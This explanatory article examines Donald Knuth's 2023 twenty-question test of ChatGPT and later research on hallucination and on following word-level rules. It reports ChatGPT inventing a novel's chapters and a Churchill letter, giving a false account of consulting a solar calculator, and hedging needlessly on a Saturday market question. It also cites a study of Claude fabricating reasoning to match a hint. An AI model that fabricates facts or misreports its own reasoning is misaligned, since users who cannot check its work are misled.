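# Donald Knuth's Twenty Questions for ChatGPT (2023)

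## How Knuth put his questions to ChatGPT

In April 2023 the American computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote twenty questions for ChatGPT, the chat program that OpenAI had released the previous November. A graduate student put them to the program, and Knuth sent the answers, with his comments, in a letter to the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. He later posted the letter on his page at Stanford University. Knuth (2023) judged the prose better than nearly all the copy that people write, but found that several of the facts were made up. This was an informal test of what the program could do, in which one expert wrote a short list of questions and got one answer to each.

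### The correspondence

Knuth, a native of Milwaukee, was 85 at the time. He is best known for *The Art of Computer Programming*, which he began in 1962 as a single book of twelve chapters and has not finished; five volumes have come out since 1968. Its central subject is the analysis of algorithms, the mathematical study of their "performance and resource needs" (Royal Society, *Professor Donald Knuth FRS*). That work and the books won him the 1974 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Donald Ervin Knuth*). He also wrote the typesetting program TeX, first released in 1978, which physicists and mathematicians now use to produce most of their literature (Stanford, *Biographical Profile*). He has spent decades on how text looks and reads as well as on mathematics, and his comments on ChatGPT range from binomial coefficients to hyphens.

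Wolfram founded Wolfram Research, the company that makes Mathematica, a program for symbolic and numerical mathematics. In February 2023 he published a long explanation of how ChatGPT works. Knuth opens his letter by thanking Wolfram for a detailed reply, and later mentions some computer code that Wolfram had shown him the day before. Three of the twenty questions are partly jokes between the two men. In two of them Knuth asks what each man says to the other about ChatGPT, and in the third he complains about a value that Mathematica returns.

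Knuth dates the experiment to 7 April 2023. He shared the results with a few friends the next day, kept mentioning them in conversation, and put them online because people asked him to. The page has no publication date, but it ends with a further exchange with Wolfram from early May, so its present version is no older than that. It was public by 20 May, when Willison (2023) quoted its closing remarks on his weblog and HackerNews Digest Daily's *Hacker News Top Stories* (2023) listed it among the day's leading items on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

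In the May exchange, Knuth asked Wolfram for a function in the Wolfram Language, the language of Mathematica, that would use a particular operator to convert a base-16 string such as "2b" into its number, 43. He added in a postscript that he might have asked ChatGPT. Wolfram first suggested a built-in function instead, then gave Knuth's question word for word to GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-4 produced one line of code that used the operator, and Knuth called it the best possible answer. He noted that Wolfram had run the model at "Temperature 0.7", adding "whatever that means".

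### The program under test

*What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (Wolfram, 2023) explains how ChatGPT generates text, a process whose last step uses the temperature setting. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only about 3,000 are whole words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. ChatGPT picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It answers a user's question by continuing the text that begins with the question.

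Counting word sequences in existing text could not supply those probabilities. Wolfram points out that English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and some 60 trillion possible triples. A crawl of the web might yield a few hundred billion words and digitized books another hundred billion, so most longer sequences have never appeared in any text. The model has to estimate their likelihood, using 175 billion adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights through repeated small corrections, but the model does not store the training text. It also doesn't look facts up, so it produces an accurate chapter count and an invented one in the same way. The model receives each token as a number rather than as a row of letters, which matters when Knuth asks, in question 12, for a sentence made only of five-letter words.

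Always taking the most probable token gives flat text that soon begins to repeat itself, so the program sometimes picks a less probable one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often. In the standard formula, if the model gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, the program picks it at temperature *T* with probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent when *T* is 1, they have roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent when *T* is 0.5, and as *T* approaches zero the first candidate's probability approaches 100 percent. Wolfram reports that 0.8 seems to work best for essays and says there is no theory behind the figure. Because of this randomness, Knuth's questions would probably get different answers if they were put to ChatGPT a second time.

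A model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions, and it tends to wander in longer passages. OpenAI therefore trained its model further on human judgments. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI (2022) explained that people first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model by quality. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the first so that its answers would score well. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes produced "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which was hard to fix partly because this stage of training had no source of truth to check against. Answers ran long because the human trainers preferred ones that looked comprehensive. ChatGPT could also respond that it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question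 was slightly rephrased.

Knuth does not name the model that answered him. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, three and a half weeks before the test, but only to paying subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Until August, even subscribers' new chats started with the older model, GPT-3.5, unless the user switched. Knuth writes that his student pointed him to a paper on GPT-4, a model that was "apparently behind a paywall" and did better than the system the student could use. Readers generally infer from this remark that the answers came from GPT-3.5, which is very likely right. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation, but on a simulated bar exam GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth.

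The version of ChatGPT that most people had in April also could not search the web, so any facts in the answers had to come from the model's weights. OpenAI began offering browsing to all subscribers as a beta feature on 12 May. In a note that September, it described ChatGPT without browsing as limited to data from before September 2021.

### The questions

Knuth thought of the questions while cycling home from the university. In slightly shortened form they were:

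| No. | Question | No. | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does Donald Knuth say to Stephen Wolfram about ChatGPT? | 11 | Write a sonnet that is also a haiku. |
| 2 | What does Stephen Wolfram say to Donald Knuth about ChatGPT? | 12 | Write a sentence of only 5-letter words. |
| 3 | Why does Mathematica give the wrong value for the binomial coefficient of −1 and −1? | 13 | Write an essay without the word "the". |
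| 4 | Who wrote Beethoven's 10th Symphony? | 14 | Use bad grammar three times in one sentence. |
| 5 | What is an optimystic? | 15 | Devise a recipe with blueberries, granola and wonton skin. |
| 6 | Where and when will the sun be directly overhead in Japan on July 4? | 16 | What did Winston Churchill think of Alan Turing? |
| 7 | Why did you say that? | 17 | Ask a question in Conan Doyle's dancing men font. |
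| 8 | Does Donald Trump eat betel nuts? | 18 | Will the NASDAQ rise on Saturday? |
| 9 | What themes are in Richard Rodgers's *Flower Drum Song* ballet? | 19 | What is the most beautiful algorithm? |
| 10 | How many chapters are in *The Haj* by Leon Uris? | 20 | What is the most ugly algorithm? |

"I wanted to see the _form_ of the answers," Knuth told Wolfram. He was not interested in the information itself, which explains why the list looks odd as a test of knowledge. Some questions have a plain answer that is easy to check, such as the number of chapters in a novel. Others contain a trap: stock markets do not trade on Saturdays, and a sonnet has fourteen lines while a haiku has three. Beethoven completed nine symphonies, so a good answer to question 4 has to deal with a work that he never finished and that others have tried to complete. The question about the most beautiful algorithm has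 no correct answer, though some replies are better than others.

In 1968, just before a trip to Japan, Knuth's father put Question 6 to ELIZA, an early conversation program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He asked because he wanted a photograph of himself without any shadow. ELIZA replied "Why do you ask?", which disappointed him. Question 7 makes sense only as a follow-up to Question 6. Knuth used it to check whether ChatGPT could work out what "you" and "that" referred to.

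Knuth wrote that most of the questions test "orthogonal kinds of skills", so success at one should be only weakly related to success at another. He deliberately made some exceptions. Questions 1 and 2 differ only in who is speaking to whom, and he was glad he had included both because the answers were dramatically different. He mentions 19 and 20 as a second such pair. Asking near-identical questions is a sensible test, given OpenAI's own warning about small changes of wording. But with only one answer to each question, the difference could have come from swapping the names or from the random choice of tokens, which could also have produced different answers if the student had asked question 1 twice. Several answers to each version would have distinguished these explanations.

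### What one run can reveal

Knuth wrote all twenty questions before he had any idea what ChatGPT would answer. The student then entered them on ChatGPT's public web page. Knuth printed the questions and answers verbatim and lightly edited only his own commentary before posting it. This was careful work for an amusement between friends, because fixing the list in advance and publishing every answer kept him from picking out the most embarrassing replies or adding a question aimed at a weakness he had just found.

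Knuth also does not say which version of the program the student used, although OpenAI had updated the model several times since its launch, or whether the student asked everything in a single conversation. The student must have asked questions 6 and 7 in the same conversation, since the answer to 7 refers back to 6. If all twenty were in one conversation, each answer may have depended on the earlier ones, because the model processes the whole preceding text at every step.

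Knuth had no answer key and gave no marks, so his experiment differed greatly from a formal benchmark such as MMLU, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. MMLU consists of 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. Its writers settled the correct options beforehand, so a program can mark the answers and calculate a percentage score. If Knuth had marked his twenty answers and half had passed, the usual 95 percent margin of error would have been about 22 percentage points either way, compared with less than one for 14,000 questions. Even that margin understates the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes a random sample from a larger pool of questions, and Knuth chose his by hand to be unlike one another.

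The uncertainty is even greater for any single skill. One failure in one attempt is compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent. Readers can't tell from Knuth's page how often ChatGPT invented the contents of novels in April 2023, or whether it did so more often than it broke rules of wording.

But a single run can uncover a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count. On a multiple-choice test, a model can give only the wrong answers that the test's writers supplied. Knuth's questions let ChatGPT answer in its own words, and its answers included a detailed table of contents that no edition of the book contains and a letter by Churchill that Knuth believed to be a fabrication. One specific falsehood presented as fact is enough to prove that this kind of failure happens, and it gives someone with more time a reason to measure how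 often. OpenAI itself published just ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 failed, as an example of the failure cases it hoped outsiders would contribute.

The list also had the advantage over published tests of being new. Knuth had just made it up, so ChatGPT's training data could not have contained it. Training data that includes a test's questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination, can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. OpenAI acknowledged that a minority of the exam problems it gave GPT-4 had appeared in the model's training data, although the company believed the results were representative. Once Knuth posted his questions, they could end up in the training data of later models.

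The marking is probably the weakest part of the design. Knuth wrote the questions and was the only judge of the answers, though he was not an expert on some of the subjects. He admitted that he did not remember enough physics to check the answer about the sun, and relied on a correspondent, Peter Weigel, who did the geometry. For *The Haj*, he gave the real number of chapters in each part, but he wrote that the novel has four parts and then listed five. Knuth included every answer in full, so readers can check any verdict they doubt.

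## Questions of fact: sound answers, errors and inventions

Nine of the twenty questions (3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 16 and 18) depend mainly on facts. Knuth praised ChatGPT's replies about Beethoven and Donald Trump but found serious mistakes in most of the others. Some are ordinary errors, such as a slip in algebra, and others are fabrications, such as the table of contents for *The Haj*. Checking the answers also reveals problems that Knuth did not mention, including one in his own question about Mathematica.

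### The binomial coefficient of −1 and −1

The binomial coefficient $C(n,k)$, written Binomial[n,k] in Mathematica, is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For example, $C(4,2)=6$. This definition makes no sense for negative numbers, so mathematicians extend the coefficients to them by keeping the rules that hold for positive numbers. Two of those rules conflict when $n=k=-1$.

Knuth asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. ChatGPT replied that the expression is undefined, that Mathematica returns 0, and that 0 is incorrect. Knuth called this answer "fouled up beautifully". Mathematica actually returns 1, and Knuth thinks it should return 0. He wrote that everybody whose work depends heavily on binomial coefficients knows this, and that the definition has been settled for more than fifty years.

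The case for 0 comes from Pascal's identity, which makes each entry in Pascal's triangle the sum of the two above it:

$$C(n,k) = C(n-1,k-1) + C(n-1,k)$$

If *n* and *k* are both 0, the left side is 1, because there is one way to choose nothing from nothing. On the right, $C(-1,0)$ is 1, since the standard extension gives 1 whenever *k* is 0. That leaves $1 = C(-1,-1) + 1$, so $C(-1,-1)$ must be 0.

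The case for 1 comes from symmetry. Choosing $k$ things to take is the same as choosing $n-k$ things to leave, so $C(n,k)=C(n,n-k)$. Setting $n=k=-1$ gives $C(-1,-1)=C(-1,0)=1$. As long as $C(-1,0)$ is 1, no definition can satisfy both rules.

Both values also appear as the coefficient of $x^{-1}$ in the expansion of $1/(1+x)$, or $(1+x)^{-1}$. If *x* is between −1 and 1, the series is $1 - x + x^2 - \dots$, which has no $x^{-1}$ term, so the coefficient is 0. If *x* is larger than 1, the series is $x^{-1} - x^{-2} + x^{-3} - \dots$, and the coefficient is 1.

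ChatGPT found neither argument. It quoted the usual formula, $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$, correctly and then substituted −1 like this:

$$\frac{(-1)!}{(-1-(-1))!} = \frac{1}{0}$$

ChatGPT omitted the factor *k*! from the denominator. The remaining factor, 0!, equals 1, but ChatGPT treated it as 0. It also used 1 for (−1)!, which has no finite value. With *k*! restored, the expression is $(-1)!/((-1)!\,0!)$, and cancelling the two infinite factors leaves 1, the value Mathematica actually gives.

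Although that cancellation is not legitimate arithmetic, a limit can justify it. According to Wolfram's reference page *Binomial*, Mathematica takes the limit as both arguments approach −1 together, so the infinite factors cancel and the result is 1. Wolfram's *PascalBinomial* documents a second function that takes *k* to −1 first, while *n* still differs slightly from −1. Only the denominator is then infinite, so the result is 0.

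The second function exists largely because of this dispute. Wolfram explained in *Yet More New Ideas and New Functions* (July 2024) that early versions of Mathematica used Knuth's definition, but the company found that it led to subtle inconsistencies and switched to the other one in 2008. Some users objected, including Knuth, whom Wolfram calls "vociferous". The company considered adding an option to Binomial, but this would have broken its conventions for mathematical functions. It also kept looking for a single right answer. After historical research, it concluded that two definitions had existed since before 1950, with no obvious winner, and added PascalBinomial for the one Knuth prefers.

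Wolfram's Binomial breaks Pascal's identity only where *n* and *k* are both 0, while PascalBinomial is generally not symmetric for negative *n*. Binomial therefore has fewer exceptions, but anyone who uses Pascal's identity in a proof has to remember that one.

So the premise of question 3 was disputed, and Knuth overstated how settled the matter was. A good answer in 2023 would have corrected the word "wrong" and described the two conventions. GPT-5 Pro, a later OpenAI model, did this in an answer that a user posted online in August 2025. It derived 1 from symmetry, mentioned that this value breaks Pascal's identity, and recommended PascalBinomial to anyone who wanted 0. By then Wolfram's explanation had been public for a year, and the user noted that the question might have been in the training data.

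### The sun over Japan

Question 6 asked where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan on 4 July. ChatGPT answered that this would happen at noon at 30.3 degrees north, 130.9 degrees east, which it said was in the city of Kagoshima.

The sun is directly overhead at places whose latitude equals its declination, its angle north or south of the equator. A common approximation for the *N*th day of the year is

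$$\delta \approx 23.44^\circ \times \sin\left(360^\circ \times \frac{284+N}{365}\right)$$

July 4 is day 185 of the year, which gives a solar declination of about 22.9 degrees north. The table compares this with the latitudes of four places in Japan.

| Place | Latitude (°N) | Sun's distance from overhead at its highest | Shadow of a 1-metre stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagoshima | 31.5 | 8.6° | 15 cm |
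| Naha, Okinawa | 26.2 | 3.3° | 6 cm |
| Hateruma, the southernmost inhabited island | 24.1 | 1.2° | 2 cm |
| Okinotorishima, a remote Pacific reef | 20.4 | 2.5° | 4 cm |

No Japanese land lies at 22.9 degrees north, so the correct answer is "nowhere". Hateruma is about 130 kilometres too far north, and Okinotorishima is about 280 kilometres too far south. The sun does pass directly over Okinotorishima, but around 22 May and 21 July.

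ChatGPT almost gave this answer itself. It put Japan's southern limit at about 24 degrees north, and the sun is never directly overhead north of the Tropic of Cancer, at 23.4 degrees. The coordinates don't match the city either. They fall near the southern tip of Tanegashima, an island about 140 kilometres south of Kagoshima.

Peter Weigel, the correspondent who checked the answer for Knuth, calculated that Kagoshima is about 8 degrees north of the Tropic of Cancer, too far for the sun to be directly overhead even at midsummer. By his calculation, a metre-long stick there would cast a 14-centimetre shadow on 21 June and a slightly longer one on 4 July. He suggested Naha as a better answer, "but also not perfect", though Hateruma would have been better still. Weigel also rejected the time. Japan's clocks are set to the sun's position at 135 degrees east, and Kagoshima is west of that line,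 so the sun is highest there at about 12:22 in early July.

The reply Knuth's father got from ELIZA in 1968 was useless but contained no false statement, because ELIZA only matched keywords in the user's sentence to stock phrases. Knuth adds that his father eventually took his photograph without a shadow. Knuth doesn't say where, but it can't have been on Japan's main islands, which lie north of the Tropic of Cancer, where the sun is never directly overhead.

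For question 7, the student asked ChatGPT why it had said that. ChatGPT replied that it had entered the date and location into a solar calculator, which had returned the coordinates. Knuth wrote that ChatGPT passed his test of the words "you" and "that" "with flying colors", although the answer was repetitive.

However, the answer was almost certainly false as an explanation. In late March 2023 OpenAI had begun giving a small group of users access to plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside programs, but the public version could not do this. A working solar calculator would also have returned a latitude near 22.9 degrees. ChatGPT seems to have produced a plausible account of how someone might answer the question, and Knuth does not mention in his comment that it was untrue.

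*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 post by the AI company Anthropic, describes similar behavior in a later model. Researchers gave the company's model Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint, and Claude made up reasoning to agree with the hint instead of working through the steps.

### A novel's chapters and a prime minister's letter

Knuth's question 10 asked how many chapters are in *The Haj*, a 1984 novel by Leon Uris. ChatGPT answered that it has 51 chapters and an epilogue, in three parts: "The Haj" with 18 chapters, "Exile" with 17 and "Return" with 16. Knuth thought this read like the best answer yet, but found it "almost totally wrong". The novel opens with a prelude and has 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth says it has four parts but lists five: "The Valley of Ayalon" (20 chapters), "The Scattering" (16), "Qumran" (10), "Jericho" (17)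 and "Nada" (14). The chapters in these five parts add up to 77, so he simply miscounted the parts.

ChatGPT's invented chapter counts also add up, since 18, 17 and 16 make 51. This is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be from a person, because a person who counted carelessly would probably get a total that didn't match. ChatGPT had already written "51" before it gave counts for the individual parts, so it could fit them to that total without any information about the book. The answer also gave the correct year of publication and main character's name alongside the false details. Knuth found it "amazing how the confident tone lends credibility to all of that made-up nonsense".

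The answer to question 16, on Winston Churchill's opinion of Alan Turing, was more careful. ChatGPT wrote that the two men were not close and that no record exists of Churchill's personal opinion. But it quoted a 1941 letter to the War Cabinet in which Churchill supposedly called the work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, "the secret weapon that will win the war". Knuth believed that the letter was "a total fabrication". His suspicion was well informed, but he did not report checking it in the archives.

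The documented history would have made a better answer. Knuth points out that Churchill met Turing at Bletchley Park in September 1941, and that Turing and three colleagues wrote to Churchill the following month to ask for more staff. Churchill ordered his chief military assistant to give them what they needed. ChatGPT described a letter from Churchill in the right year and on the right subject, but left out the real letter from Turing and his colleagues. The false quotation was also unnecessary, because ChatGPT then said that the letter did not mention Turing.

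### Misread questions and misplaced caution

Question 9 asked about the themes in Richard Rodgers's *Flower Drum Song* ballet. ChatGPT corrected Knuth's spelling of the composer's name, "Rogers", without comment. It said the musical has no ballet version, then discussed identity, love, the generation gap, and racism. Most shows by Rodgers and his partner Oscar Hammerstein included a ballet, and Knuth meant the one within this musical. By "themes" he meant the tunes of songs that the ballet reprises, such as "Grant Avenue". He still considered ChatGPT's four themes "spot on". The question's wording was partly to blame, and many people who don't know musicals would have misread it in the same way. ChatGPT didn't ask for clarification, which would have been useful.

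Knuth called the answer about Beethoven's Tenth Symphony "excellent". ChatGPT said that Beethoven had left only sketches of the work when he died in 1827. Knuth listed three facts that it omitted: people once called Brahms's First Symphony "Beethoven's 10th"; the Royal Philharmonic Society performed Barry Cooper's completion of the first movement in 1988; and a project called "Beethoven X" used AI to reconstruct two further movements, which premiered on 9 October 2021. ChatGPT could reasonably have missed that premiere, which came just after its training data largely ended. The other two facts were much older, and Brahms's symphony would have been the most interesting reply because the question asked who wrote the piece.

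The student also asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday. ChatGPT said that it had no real-time information, that many factors influence share prices, and that investors should consult a financial adviser. Knuth judged the answer "Bad" because stock markets do not trade on Saturdays. The question could be answered without a forecast or current data.

Similar wording worked well for question 8, about whether Donald Trump eats betel nuts, a stimulant that people chew in parts of Asia. ChatGPT answered that it had no specific information about Trump's diet and added a note about the health risks. Knuth wrote "Bravo" and also liked how it had generalized from "eat" to "personal habits". But ChatGPT did not reliably decline to guess, since it expressed doubt about the stock market, where the answer was certain, and none about the chapters of *The Haj*.

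### Why models fabricate with confidence

While writing his comments, Knuth read a *Washington Post* story about Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had accused of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska. ChatGPT had cited a *Post* article from March 2018, but neither the trip nor the article existed. Knuth asked how one trains an AI "to make up such convincing lies".

Research since then suggests that developers do not have to train for this deliberately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that any such model can also act as a classifier that sorts valid statements from false ones, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. When this classifier often fails, the model must also generate errors:

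$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the classifier's error rate. *V* is the set of plausible valid statements, and *E* is the set of plausible false ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and this gap is usually small after this first stage. For birthdays the middle term is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one.

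A model can learn spelling and grammar from many examples because they follow patterns, but nothing in the rest of the text helps it predict a stranger's birthday. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth wrong. The result builds on a method by Turing, the subject of question 16, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new.

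The number of chapters in *The Haj* is probably such a fact. Training text contains many descriptions of novels, but few give the number of chapters, so ChatGPT could describe the book very well and still have to guess that number. However, the proof assumes error-free training text and covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further after that stage, and could in principle have taught it to admit ignorance more often.

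Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors.

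They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 percent. Three of the four authors did this work at OpenAI, which has an interest in treating fabrication as an industry-wide scoring problem, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic about guessing.

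Scoring explains why a model guesses, but human ratings may be a more direct cause of its confident tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, much as OpenAI's trainers preferred longer answers, and that the model trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference. This fits the ChatGPT that Knuth tested, though no one has shown how much it contributed to any of the twenty answers he received.

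Other researchers have looked inside models for what determines whether they answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal signals for whether a model recognizes a person or thing. Changing these signals could make the model invent details about unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reported a related mechanism in Claude, which declines by default until a familiar subject switches that default off. The model can then invent an answer if the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. *The Haj* fits this description well, but recognition alone can't explain the difference, because ChatGPT declined to guess about Trump, whose name was at least as familiar.

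Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision more directly in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an admission such as "I don't know". The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about what they could not answer, but on average they still favoured answering 27 percent of those questions. The parts of a model that favour answering act early in the computation, and the later parts that favour abstaining are often too weak to overcome them. These models are much smaller than the one Knuth's student probably used, so that model may not show the same pattern.

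The wording of a wrong answer gives a reader little warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each with and without a key detail. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time. Across both versions, 75 percent of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64 percent of the time and those without one 40 percent, so a reader who couldn't check an answer about *The Haj* against the book would learn little from its tone.

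## Questions of wording and taste: fluent prose, broken rules

The other eleven questions (1, 2, 5, 11 to 15, 17, 19 and 20) depend less on facts than on how ChatGPT writes. Four of them set a rule that anyone can check by counting. ChatGPT clearly broke three of these rules, but Knuth still praised two of the three answers.

### Counting words, lines and errors

Question 12 asked for a sentence that contains only five-letter words. ChatGPT wrote "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins." Five of the eight words fit, but "told" and "with" have four letters and "mirthful" has eight. Knuth noted that the sentence failed the task, but he liked that it made sense and called it "better than most people can do". That comparison is doubtful, because someone with a pencil and a few minutes can write "These seven words never break their rules", although few people could do it aloud without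 pausing.

In question 13, Knuth asked for an essay without the word "the". ChatGPT wrote five paragraphs about language, roughly 310 words. The first paragraph has no "the", the second has five, and the other three have two each. Knuth praised the first paragraph and wrote that the rest "egregiously and unforgivably disobey my rule".

Even the first paragraph may have avoided "the" partly by luck. In the last four, "the" makes up 4.3 percent of the words, slightly below its usual share in English of 5 to 7 percent. If each word had that chance of being "the", a 56-word paragraph like the first would avoid it about 9 percent of the time, since $(1-0.043)^{56} \approx 0.09$. In the answer to question 12, by contrast, Knuth's rule clearly shaped the sentence, which supports his gentler verdict on it. About one word in nine in ordinary English has five letters, so by the same kind of estimate,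 fewer than one in a thousand eight-word sentences would have five or more such words by chance.

For question 11, a sonnet that is also a haiku, ChatGPT correctly defined both forms and said that no poem could be both in the traditional sense. It then offered a compromise that opens "In fourteen lines" but has only twelve. Every line has at least nine syllables, while a haiku has lines of five, seven and five. Knuth pointed out that the poem was not a sonnet and contained no haiku, but he admired its rhythm and called the coinage "sonnet-haiku" brilliant. Eight of the twelve lines have the ten syllables usual in an English sonnet. The rhymes are also more skilful than his comments suggest. They follow the interlocking pattern ABA BCB CDC DED, apart from a half-rhyme at the end. Shelley used this pattern in "Ode to the West Wind", completing each fourteen-line section with a rhyming couplet,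 which is the only part ChatGPT's poem lacks.

Question 14 was a request for a single sentence that used bad grammar three times. The answer began "Me and him is gonna goes to the store" and continued with "we is gonna buys". This has five clear errors: the pronouns in "Me and him", "is" twice with a plural subject, and "goes" and "buys" after "gonna". A strict teacher might also count the comma that joins two complete sentences. The five errors are of three kinds, so the answer meets the request only if "three times" is read generously. Knuth did not count the errors, and wrote "Bravo for being able to overcome its own censors."

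Knuth had said that he wanted to see the form of the answers, so he was consistent in giving ChatGPT credit for understanding a request. But his praise is a poor guide to whether it could fulfill one. ChatGPT correctly gave the length of a sonnet as fourteen lines but wrote only twelve, and anyone who needed a sentence of five-letter words would have had to rewrite the one it supplied.

### Why the rules were hard

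ChatGPT's model receives tokens as numbers, so it has to learn from its training text which letters each token contains. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), the numbers that represent a token at the start of the computation do not fully encode its spelling, especially the letters after the first, and later stages reconstruct the rest. A model can therefore spell a word correctly on request and still fail at an unfamiliar task that uses the same letters.

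Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, measured such skills in several models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which is related to the model that probably answered Knuth. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a word 79 percent of the time, but it correctly located the letter's first occurrence only 29 percent of the time and its last occurrence 21 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 89, 65 and 63 percent on the same three tasks.

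Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to tokens. Uzan and Pinter found that the number of tokens in a word had little to do with accuracy. Counting accuracy depended more on the word's length and the correct count, while locating a letter was harder when it was in a long token. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, compared English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces. Only 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Both results suggest that letters are harder to handle when a token contains more of them.

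Tokens alone probably don't explain why ChatGPT used "told" and "with" in the sentence. Common short words are usually single tokens, and the models that Larni and colleagues tested gave the right length for 97.7 percent of single-token English words, with no examples and with reasoning switched off. Tokens are a more plausible explanation for "mirthful". If ChatGPT wrote "mirth" first, the word obeyed the rule until the next token added "ful".

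ChatGPT could not go back and delete a word it had written. *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023) calls such models "forward-only". The second paragraph of the essay begins "One of", after which "the" is by far the most natural continuation. A human writer would notice the problem and start the sentence again. The poem has a similar difficulty, because its first line states a length that ChatGPT still has to produce.

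*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that even GPT-4 was weak at looking ahead. It could always begin a sentence with a required word, but it ended one with a required word only 40 to 60 percent of the time. The test, published three months after Knuth's experiment, includes tasks similar to two of his questions: writing a paragraph without "the", "and" or "of", and writing a sentence of at least 20 words that all have fewer than six letters. GPT-4 did best of the five models, satisfying 50.9 percent of the instructions on average.

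The instruction may also do harm. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that telling a model to avoid a word sometimes makes that word more likely, perhaps because the instruction has to name it. Each of the 2,500 prompts in that experiment concerns a single word, so the effect may be different in an essay.

Finally, a rule that applies to every word leaves little room for error. If a model chose a suitable word 90 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete an eight-word sentence correctly 43 percent of the time ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). To get nine in ten such sentences right, it would need to choose a suitable word about 98.7 percent of the time.

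### How newer models do

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with between one and twelve rules, and checked the results with a program. With only one rule, the models avoided a forbidden word 98 percent of the time, kept every word within a range of lengths 82 percent of the time, and avoided a forbidden letter 47 percent of the time. The first two figures probably overstate how well the models would do on Knuth's questions, since most words are much easier to avoid than "the", and a range of lengths is easier to satisfy than exactly five letters.

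The averages also cover large differences between models. Over the whole test, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, broke the forbidden-letter rule 511 times and GPT-5.5 broke it 58 times. In 50 of those cases, GPT-5.5 declined the task but used the forbidden letter in its explanation. In the other eight, it attempted the task and failed.

Writing without revision does not seem to be the main obstacle. When Vasileva had three models check and correct their own answers, the share that met every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. Asking models to plan first did not help consistently. In another experiment, three models got five attempts at each task, and they often failed in the same way each time.

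Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can get around the token problem. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that they spell words letter by letter in those steps. When asked to rebuild a text from a list of keystrokes, GPT-5 was right every time, while GPT-4 never was. Across that task and its reverse, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 22 for GPT-4.

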